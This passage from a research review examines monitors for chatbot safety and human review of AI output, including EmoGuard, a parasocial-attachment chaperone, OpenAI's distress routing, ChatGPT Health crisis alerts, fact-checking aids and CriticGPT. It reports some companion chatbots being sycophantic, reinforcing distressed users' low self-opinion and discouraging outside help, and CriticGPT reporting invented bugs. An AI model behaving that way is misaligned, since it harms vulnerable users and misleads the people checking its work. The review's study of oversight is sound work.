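One published example uses the character Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive. Without EmoGuard, he tells a user who has just apologised that he isn't "in the business of handouts". EmoGuard advises him to be calmer and to mention the strength found in close relationships. His reply is then kinder, but he still tells the user that everyone feels vulnerable and "only the weak let it control them". Qiu and colleagues consider it an advantage that EmoGuard keeps the character intact, but with a character like Volkov this also limits how much the monitor can improve the replies.

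EmoGuard can also update its components' instructions after a round of simulated conversations. A language model playing a psychologist reads the conversations in which the user's depression score rose by three points or more and lists the likely causes, which the system adds to the instructions.

### Results with simulated patients

To test the chatbots, GPT-4o simulated patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, using profiles written by clinical psychologists. The simulated patients talked to four popular characters on Character.AI, a platform for role-playing chatbots, in each of two conversational styles, Meow and Roar. For each combination of character, style and disorder, three patients had eight conversations of ten rounds each. Another model steered the conversations towards sensitive topics.

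Each simulated patient took a psychological test before and after every conversation. For depression it was the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about the past two weeks, and for delusions the Peters Delusions Inventory. For psychosis it was the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which a clinician normally fills in after an interview. Qiu and colleagues counted any rise in the score as deterioration. These are the rates without EmoGuard, averaged over the four characters:

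| | Meow style | Roar style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

The paper's headline claim that more than 34.4% of simulations ended in deterioration uses the lowest of the six figures, which average 59%. However, many of the score increases were small. On the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, an increase of five points or more is clinically significant, and only 10.4% of the depression conversations in the Roar style had an increase that large.

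The researchers tested EmoGuard in two settings chosen for their high risk. The share of conversations with clinically significant worsening fell from 9.4% to zero with Alex Volkov in the Roar style, and from 4.2% to zero with a character called Possessive Demon in the Meow style.

Earlier, though, the paper reports rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same two settings without EmoGuard. Qiu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they ran the conversations again, the rate for Alex Volkov dropped by about 20 points with no monitor, twice the drop they credit to EmoGuard. A drop like that could easily happen when researchers pick settings because the first results were extreme. The samples were also tiny, with a single conversation making up 4.2% of a set of 24.

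A test with a third character, Sukuna, gives better evidence. Clinically significant worsening occurred in 33.3% of conversations without EmoGuard and in none with it. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the rate was 4.2% without the Thought Refiner, 8.3% without the Emotion Watcher and 20.8% without the component that guides the dialogue. Telling the chatbot what to do next seems to have mattered more than reading the user's mood. But the baseline is unstable here too, since the same character in the same style had a rate of 4.2% in the earlier table.

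### What a simulated patient can establish

Simulation lets researchers safely repeat a dangerous conversation with and without the monitor. It can show that the monitor's advice reaches the chatbot and changes its replies, and it can reveal what goes wrong in those replies. Qiu and colleagues found that, in conversations that ended badly, the characters often reinforced users' low opinions of themselves, encouraged them to face things alone and offered little practical help. A developer could fix much of these problems without waiting for a clinical trial.

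The scores are much harder to interpret. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, which a ten-round chat can't change. The simulated patient is given the chat history when it retakes the questionnaire, so the new score is a model's prediction of how such a person would answer after such a conversation.

That guess depends on the model. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced GPT-4o, the rate of clinically significant worsening rose from zero to 46% with Alex Volkov in the Meow style, and from 8% to 42% with Possessive Demon. Qiu and colleagues describe the two models' results as similar trends, but a developer checking whether Alex Volkov was safe in the Meow style would have got opposite answers. The models' depression ratings for 50 patient profiles were close, averaging 17.0 and 17.1, so the models probably differed in how they predicted people would react to the chats.

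Delusion scores rose in at least 75% of conversations with each character in each style, but some of that rise may be drift in the test itself. Having the same patients talk to a polite, neutral chatbot, or take the test twice with no chat in between, would have helped show how much.

A simulated patient also can't show whether real people would improve, because it doesn't close the app in annoyance, phone a friend or come back every night for a month. Qiu and colleagues rule out drawing conclusions about real-world risk from their simulated users.

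### An AI chaperone for unhealthy attachment

EmoGuard looks for distress, but a user can be content and still become too attached. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tests a monitor for parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a persona. After each message from either side, the monitor gives the conversation so far to Claude Opus 4.1 and asks five times whether the relationship is parasocial. If all five answers are yes, the system is meant to end the conversation or rephrase the chatbot's reply.

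The test set was 30 dialogues of 20 messages each, all written by Claude. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship. In another ten, the chatbot was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered the user or agreed too readily, but no such relationship developed. The last ten had neither problem. The researchers compared three rules for when to block:

| Votes needed out of five | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked | Ordinary dialogues blocked |
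|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Zero false alarms in 20 dialogues is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, which would be intolerable in a popular product. The dialogues were also easy to classify. On average, the strict rule caught the parasocial ones by the second or third message, and it caught one from the user's opening remark that the chatbot was "the only source I trust now". Real attachments often form slowly, so a monitor that catches blatant cases at once may still miss gradual ones. Claude also both wrote and judged the dialogues, so the signs of attachment in them were bound to match the ones it used to judge them.

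When a monitor checks every message and acts on the first flag, even a low rate of false alarms per message can block many conversations. Under one of the looser rules, which required three votes, the chaperone flagged 14 of the 200 messages in the sycophantic dialogues (7%), and this blocked six of the ten dialogues.

Counting flags across a dialogue would have worked much better. With the same three-vote standard, the chaperone flagged 191 of the 200 messages in the parasocial dialogues. The totals show that if it had blocked a dialogue only when at least 10 of its 20 messages were flagged, it would have blocked every parasocial dialogue and no others. However, it could not have acted before the tenth message.

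Rath and colleagues accept some delay, arguing that a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, while a miss usually just postpones detection until the next turn. This is reasonable for attachment but not for a suicidal crisis, because the person may not send another message.

The chaperone used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) as an ordinary chatbot. A system that needs five yes votes could save some of these tokens by stopping at the first no. Rath and colleagues measured only detection and didn't test the blocking or rephrasing.

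### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 companion-chatbot conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding transcripts that were purely role-played stories. Three to five people read each transcript and marked 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgement about one's own feelings. Separately, they marked 35 kinds of harm, but only where the text linked the harm to the chatbot, so sadness about a job loss, for example, didn't count.

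At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations (10.5%). A monitor that flagged a conversation at the first sign of any of these behaviours would have flagged all 72, and at most 12 of them (one in six) showed visible harm.

The most widespread behaviour, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations. This included asking a character about its life as a spy. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages marked for any of the behaviours.

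Nguyen and colleagues argue that a companion app should respond to signs that recur and appear together, rather than to a single sign. Treating a chatbot as a friend means little by itself, but it may mean more if the user also defers to it on important decisions, gets upset when it changes and stops turning to other people.

The invented dialogues of Rath and colleagues support the statistical half of this argument, because counting flags separated the dialogues much better than acting on the first flag. The idea that recurring patterns lead to harm has less support. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare alert rules, and their account of harm comes from 12 people. The behaviours and harms also overlap partly by definition, because "emotional dependence" is one of the overreliance behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms. Long conversations have more room for both, and the conversations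 varied enormously in length.

The data also provide little evidence of how reliance develops, because only 63 participants had usable timestamps and half of their histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

### From a good detector to a useful alert

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise the behaviours. They ran three open models on their own computers so that no company would receive the conversations. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found and equals 1 when both are perfect. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.70 or higher, but choosing the best of many combinations on the same data inflates the scores.

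The test sets also contained one real case for every four other messages, a far higher share than in ordinary chat. The detector for emotional deference, for instance, had an F1 of 0.93. If it found 93% of real cases and 93% of its flags were right, it wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. But only 87 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection showed deference. On the full collection, the same detector would give about 81 correct flags and 221 wrong ones, so roughly a quarter of its flags would be right. The real figure might be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages in the test sets hard to tell apart from real cases.

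No model detected two of the behaviours: users saying they no longer need to talk to other people, and users returning compulsively to the chatbot. These were the rarest, with five instances and one respectively, but they are among the most worrying. A record of when someone opens the app would probably reveal compulsive use better than the text does.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a high-stakes step. If a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge their feelings, it could first ask what they think, or offer several interpretations instead of one. If the user starts to rely only on the chatbot, it could suggest other sources of support. Nobody in the study received any of these responses, so it is unknown whether they help.

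### Moving distressed users to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a monitor in ChatGPT that changes which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The reasoning model takes longer to answer but follows safety guidelines more consistently.

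Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the test covered "sensitive and emotional topics" more broadly (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system routes each message separately, any switch to another model is temporary, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. The Decoder pointed out that users who don't ask may not realise anything has changed.

By October, the system was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had chosen automatic model selection or a model without reasoning. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) gives speed as the reason. Penda also picked a faster model for AI Consult so that advice would arrive in time.

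Routing is an intervention, since the user can't decline it. Its benefit depends on how many distressed messages the system recognises and how much better the second model's replies are. The companies' documents give more information about the replies than about recognition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to the default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. If 10% of replies to distressed users had been poor before the update, 2–3.5% would be poor after it.

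OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. The reduction is therefore an effect of a better assistant and doesn't show what routing added. OpenAI also judged the replies against its own standard. A calm reply that mentions a helpline can meet that standard and still make no difference to the person who reads it.

OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress in a conversation, because they may change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary. This is a step towards what Nguyen and colleagues recommend, though in the assistant itself rather than in a separate monitor.

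Needless routing may upset users even though they still get an answer. Turley made his statement because users of GPT-4o, an older model, had reacted strongly to the switching. The companion conversations suggest a possible reason. One woman, who treated her chatbot as a romantic partner, told it that she didn't know what had changed between them and that it no longer seemed invested in the relationship. A sudden change of tone could hurt most in the conversations that a distress detector picks out.

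### When ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message

A chatbot can also display a message with a helpline number without changing its reply. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for health questions, is meant to direct users at high risk of suicide to 988, the US crisis line. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a structured test that the hospital's researchers published in *Nature Medicine* that February. They wrote 60 medical scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The conditions varied factors such as the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

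The crisis message sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear when the user described a specific plan for self-harm, which clinicians treat as a sign of more immediate danger. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

If the inversion is real, making the system more sensitive would be an inefficient fix. Lowering a detector's threshold normally adds less obvious cases, but here those cases already triggered the message, and any threshold low enough to catch the most dangerous cases would catch nearly everything else too. OpenAI could still lower the threshold, because showing someone an unneeded helpline number does little harm. The alternative is a detector that responds to the features clinicians look for.

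The absence of a warning may also do harm. Someone who knows that ChatGPT shows a crisis message in serious cases could take the lack of one as a sign that their own case isn't serious, much as volunteers in the mammogram experiments missed more cancers when the aid hadn't flagged them.

The finding rests on few scenarios. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three mental health pairs among the released cases, so at most six of the 60 scenarios could have tested the crisis message. The 16 conditions add interactions but no new kinds of crisis.

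Their main criticism concerns the study's other result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 interactions based on just four scenarios. The exam-style prompts also required the model to answer with one of four letters, barred clarifying questions and limited it to the information given. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that, on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

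Natural wording didn't always help. On the four original emergency scenarios, six other models understated the urgency in 17% of answers with the exam prompt and 50% with free text. In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed one level below going to the emergency department now.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, and they didn't study the crisis alert. An exam-style prompt might suppress the alert by making a message look less like a request for help. But the higher-risk and lower-risk scenarios used the same format, so the format alone wouldn't explain why the alert was more reliable for the lower-risk ones. Mount Sinai notes that the test covered the product at one point in time and that later versions may behave differently.

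### Can a reminder make things worse?

A crisis message that appears at the right moment helps only if someone acts on it. The heeding rate for this kind of monitor is the share of people who call after seeing the message, and neither the ChatGPT Health test nor OpenAI's figures on reply quality measure it.

A few of the donated companion conversations show that good advice can hurt. One chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist instead of working things out alone. She replied that she couldn't afford one and that she was starting to hate herself. The advice was sound, and a monitor checking the reply would have passed it, but it failed because she couldn't act on it. A message that only repeats "seek professional help" leaves the problem of cost, which a free helpline would avoid.

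Reminding lonely people that they are talking to a machine raises a similar worry. A reminder could help someone who has started to believe that the chatbot is conscious or infallible, but many users already know it is a machine. Another woman, who was afraid of losing her boyfriend, wrote that it made her sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else. A reminder would have given her no new information and drawn attention to what she was missing.

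A man told Replika about his wife's affair, and it replied by asking for his name. This in effect reminded him, while he was heartbroken, that he was talking to a machine, and he demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

These three people come from a group that Nguyen and colleagues selected because something had gone wrong, so their cases show that a reminder can hurt, but not how often it does. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend reminders for users who are repeatedly distressed about the relationship, including reminders that a companion's memory or personality may change. Such a warning might be kinder than just saying that the chatbot isn't human, because it prepares people for a loss that does happen. In a trial, researchers could randomly assign the timing and wording of reminders, then ask people some weeks later about their loneliness and contact with others. Counting how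 many users close the app after a reminder would be easier, but it would treat a person who leaves in despair as a success.

Reminders to take a break usually run on a timer. A timer protects privacy because it needs no access to what the user has written, but it can't distinguish someone in distress from someone enjoying a long story. Nguyen and colleagues call conversation length a coarse proxy for risk, and 41 of the 155 transcripts they started with contained only role-played stories. A timer that restarts with each session would also miss a person who comes back 20 times a day for five minutes at a time.

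Alerting a parent or a trusted contact brings in someone who can act in the real world, but a false alarm does much more harm than needlessly showing someone a helpline number. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis and that a detector catches 90% of these, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, or about 11 false alerts for every true one. That ratio is tolerable for showing helpline numbers but much harder to accept for alerting families, especially if a teenager has confided something about the parent who receives the alert. Having a trained person review each alert first would reduce the false alarms, but it would also cause some delay and mean that another stranger reads the conversation.

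### Whether people hold back when watched

The privacy dispute affects both whether a monitor is acceptable and how well it works. Sharing details of private life with companion chatbots was the most frequent of the 14 behaviours, with 608 instances, and several participants seem to have talked freely because the chatbot felt safe. A monitor that reads only the text depends on people being this open.

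Suppose 100 people in crisis would all tell a chatbot about it, and a monitor would recognise 80 of them. If 20 of the 100 keep quiet because they know someone may be alerted, the monitor will recognise only 64 (80% of the remaining 80). Those 20 also lose whatever comfort the conversation would have given them.

None of the studies of EmoGuard, the AI chaperone or companion conversations compared what people disclose with and without a monitor. The survey that collected the companion conversations offers weak evidence that people care who reads their chats. Of 303 users, 167 agreed to donate their conversations, and 37 of those sent only screenshots. But people who refuse to give researchers years of intimate messages may still tell the chatbot just as much.

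How much users hold back probably depends on who receives the monitor's output and whether users know about the monitor. EmoGuard passes its advice only to the chatbot, so users have less reason to hold back than if it alerted their parents. A company could also avoid the effect by not mentioning the monitor, but then users couldn't decide whether to talk while being monitored. OpenAI's router is only partly disclosed, since the company has described it publicly but ChatGPT tells users which model is active only when they ask.

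Nguyen and colleagues see a conflict in their own proposal. A monitor that recognises recurring patterns has to keep track of intimate conversations over time, whereas one that reacts to single messages doesn't need to store them. That record could become a lasting profile of a user's vulnerabilities, and a company could use it to keep them chatting longer. They recommend collecting as little as possible, telling users what is being detected and giving them some control over it.

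They also ask who should decide when reliance on a chatbot has become a problem. For someone with few friends and no money for therapy, a companion chatbot may be one of the few sources of support, and an interruption meant to protect them could take it away. They want users and clinicians to help set the thresholds for intervention. An app could, for example, let adults choose in advance which patterns it should mention to them and whom, if anyone, it may contact. Yan's results with permission rules suggest that choices made in advance may protect people less than decisions made at the time.

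## Fact-checking and review: warnings and second opinions for the human checker

Fact-checking is a good way to study how people use a monitor's output, because it is easier to tell whether a chatbot's sentence is true than whether its reply harmed someone. Researchers can give people different kinds of help with the same sentence and see which kind leads them to the right answer.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of such experiments at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in reply to realistic user requests. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

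The researchers built the monitor, a second model, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations as evidence, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

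The human checkers were online workers with no special skill in checking facts. On their own they judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the model. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, below people's. Most of the experiments concern these sentences, where people can add the most and the model's advice is most likely to be wrong.

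### Evidence, reasons or a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the model's output, from only a list of search results to the full output, including the verdict and confidence score. All nine also saw warnings that the information could mislead them.

Only one kind of help made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy on the 280 sentences: the search results and selected quotations without any reasoning or verdict. Here is how often people were right with that help, with no help, and with the reasoning and verdict added:

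| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.

People who saw the model's reasoning and verdict agreed with it more often than people who had no help, by about 15 percentage points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. They were more willing to agree, but no better at telling good verdicts from bad ones. The quotations did improve people's judgement, helping when the model was right and doing no detectable harm when it was wrong.

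One likely reason is that people can accept a verdict without weighing the evidence, and the model's reasoning gives them a ready-made argument for it. When they see only quotations, they have to draw their own conclusion. The quotations can also be accurate and relevant when the verdict is wrong, for example if the model found the right page but misread it.

When the model was wrong, showing its verdict alone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but showing the verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score did. A label such as "low (65%)" gave people little help in deciding which verdicts to doubt, because every score on these sentences was low.

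Carelessness doesn't fully explain the result either. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of ratings right, both to people without help and to people who saw the model's reasoning and verdict. On the sentences the model had misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of people without help from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than those without help.

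The best kind of help depends on how often the model is right. If people always responded as they did in the table, showing the verdict would beat showing only the evidence once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, however, the model alone would do better than a person who had seen its verdict, so there is almost no range in which showing the verdict is best. The calculation is rough, since people would probably do better on easier sentences.

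### Letting the model's confidence decide who checks

Jain and colleagues also divided the work, accepting the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of human checkers for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, because the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy and people's accuracy fell less than the model's on sentences that were hard for it.

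Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the human checkers could see the quotations. But that comparison probably overstates the value of the quotations, because some of those checkers had taken part in earlier experiments and so had more practice. In a later round, the researchers used a more practised pool and tested checkers with and without help at the same time. Accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotations, a negligible difference.

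Practised people also did worse when they saw the model's full output, which included its reasoning, verdict and confidence score. On the low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with the full output. Meyer and Bitan's work on warnings suggests why. As people get better at a task, a monitor can help them less, but its mistakes can still mislead them.

Better help for human checkers can't fix the errors the model makes with confidence. About 125 of the roughly 167 mistakes that remained at 91.3% accuracy were on sentences that no person reviewed. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

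### CriticGPT and invented bugs

An earlier OpenAI experiment gave reviewers written criticism instead of evidence. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. To create training and test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers could then compare the model's reviews with other people's by checking whether each mentioned the known bug.

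CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code where ChatGPT had made the errors itself.

However, CriticGPT reported bugs that didn't exist much more often than people did. The more problems a review listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an invented one. The researchers could adjust this trade-off between misses and false alarms by making the model's reviews longer or shorter.

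In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's review and edited it. The edited reviews were much more thorough than those by people alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, which does little to catch bugs the model missed. Jain and colleagues later noted that people with CriticGPT could not exceed the model's own performance.

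McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When it found a problem, they showed the criticism to a second person. In 24% of cases, that person judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of the difference probably reflects real faults that the first rater had missed. But the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a confident criticism may have persuaded some raters to mark down a good answer.

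The code samples were short, and people had planted many of the bugs. These results therefore don't show how well a critic would find the silent faults that programmers miss in larger projects.

### Explanations that reveal a bad reason

An explanation should help people reject bad advice if it shows that the advice rests on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in the randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Sebin cite. According to McKnight's Senior Living, each clinician read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The cases included two without AI help, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

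The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were images showing what the model had relied on.

Clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by about nine points when accompanied by explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by just over four points.

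Some of the explanations made the problem visible. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour said clinicians had to understand both the explanation and what it was communicating. A highlighted patch on an image is harder to check than a quotation, because it shows which area influenced the model's output but not how. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study were evidence about the question itself, so people could use them without working out how the model had reached its answer.

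In the same study, when the models gave explanations, the biased one lowered clinicians' accuracy by about twice as much as the standard one raised it. On these figures, a hospital's clinicians would do better without a model that was biased for more than about three in ten patients. The study used written cases in a survey, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller when clinicians can examine the patient, or larger when they are in a hurry.

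### Fabricated cheating alerts

Duolingo tested how trained reviewers respond to wrong alerts in their normal work. The company runs an online English exam that people use for university admissions and visas. AI models flag possible cheating, and human proctors review the recordings and decide whether to uphold the alerts. One model flags possible copy-typing, where test-takers type out text they are reading instead of composing an answer.

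*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes an experiment in which researchers attached fabricated copy-typing alerts to particular moments in past exam sessions with no cheating. Proctors reviewed the alerts as part of their ordinary work and upheld half of them, although they usually scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. Their judgements did not affect anyone's exam result.

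Duolingo then changed its instructions without changing the model or the screen. The new guidelines told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. The share of alerts that proctors rejected rose for both kinds:

| | Fabricated alerts rejected | Genuine alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 50% | 9% |
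| New instructions | 71% | 13% |

Under the new instructions, proctors became stricter with all alerts and so let some more cheating through. But they also seem to have become better at telling genuine alerts from fabricated ones. Under the standard model in signal detection theory, proctors who had only become stricter would have rejected about 22% of genuine alerts if they rejected 71% of fabricated ones, but these proctors rejected only 13% of genuine alerts. Duolingo ran the two studies one after the other and did not randomly assign the instructions, so other changes, including practice, could explain part of the improvement.

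Whether the new instructions are worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false and how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accusing someone and missing a cheat were equally bad, the new instructions would be better whenever more than about 16% of alerts were false. If a false accusation is worse, that threshold would be lower.

Lee reports a false-positive rate of 1% for the copy-typing detector. If 2% of test-takers copied text and the detector caught 80% of them, about 38% of its alerts would be false, well above that 16%.

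Proctors' decisions can also affect later versions of a monitor, because developers may use those decisions as training data. If proctors approve false alerts, the model may learn to treat them as correct. It may also learn to treat correct detections as errors. In Lee's example, a detector flags a hearing aid as a headphone-like object, and the proctor is asked only whether to flag the session. Answering "no" is fair to the test-taker, but as feedback it wrongly suggests that the detection was mistaken. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether it justifies a penalty.

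### First guesses, questions and general warnings

Asking proctors to find their own evidence is related to *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think at the moment of decision so that they don't accept advice too quickly. One version requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing methods on nutrition decisions in 2021, and Jain and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such methods can reduce overreliance.

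A later experiment shows that a first guess is far from complete protection. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of extra support.

The best cases for measuring judgement are those where the participant's first answer and the AI's suggestion could not both be right. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They were therefore about as likely to abandon a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice.

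The experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without a first guess, because everyone made one. A first guess at least gives people something to compare with the advice, although finding a disagreement doesn't tell them whether the guess or the advice is right. AI Consult at Penda also comments only after a clinician has written a plan.

Chen and colleagues found a significant improvement in accuracy when people saw confidence levels, but not when the AI asked them reflective questions or when they rated their own confidence. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The result for confidence levels doesn't necessarily conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding, because a confidence score is more helpful when it varies between cases than when every case is uncertain, as in the set of 280 sentences.

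General warnings are easier to add than any of these measures, but they seem to have the least effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to plausible but wrong AI answers. In one, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

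More specific help worked better in the review. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

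Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A warning could make people suspicious without leading them to check anything, or they could check and still miss the mistake. These cases are hard to tell apart if researchers measure only the final decision, and few of the studies in the review measured scepticism or verification directly.

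### Two opposing opinions

Another approach is to show people a second opinion that disagrees with the first. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this by showing two outputs from their fact-checking model, a case that the sentence was accurate and a case that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence, reasoning and verdict.

The opposing arguments prevented people from relying too much on the model's wrong verdicts, but on the sentences the model judged correctly, people in this group did no better than people without help. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for people without help, though the difference was not statistically significant.

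This wasn't a strong test of second opinions. The model had no training in arguing both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as with the next longest kind of help, so some may have ignored it. Both arguments also came from the same model, so they may share the same gaps, which an independent reviewer might be able to fill.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found a similar trade-off, in which contrasting explanations made people rely less on wrong advice but also reject more correct advice. They also note that debate between AI models has helped human judges mainly when the models had information that the judges didn't. A disagreement gives people reason to be careful, but they still need a way to settle it.

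### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

A monitor can also hide the assistant's advice before a person sees it, when the advice is likely to be wrong. This is called *suppression*. It protects people from bad advice only if the monitor can predict the assistant's mistakes, and it always risks hiding good advice.

The idea came partly from an experiment in which 40 clinicians examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI help and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, its advice led clinicians to correct a wrong diagnosis 833 times and to replace a right one with a wrong one 132 times. These new errors made up nearly half of those that remained with AI help. Yet the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

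Hiding all the advice would have done more harm than good, so the researchers looked for the range of AI scores in which advice misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding advice in that range would reduce the number of misled diagnoses by 41.7%, or about 55 of the 132. They calculated this by substituting the answers clinicians had given without AI; no clinician used a tool that sometimes hid its advice. They also used the same readings to find the range and estimate the benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

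*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) simulated hiding AI predictions, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate "auditor" model hid predictions that seemed likely to be wrong or uncertain.

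The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but rules determined how they responded to the AI. Under these rules, they always accepted a more serious prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted a more serious prediction 20% of the time. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

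The researchers measured accuracy by how well the decisions separated patients who had the bad outcome from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested three auditors, and the last column gives the best result from any of them:

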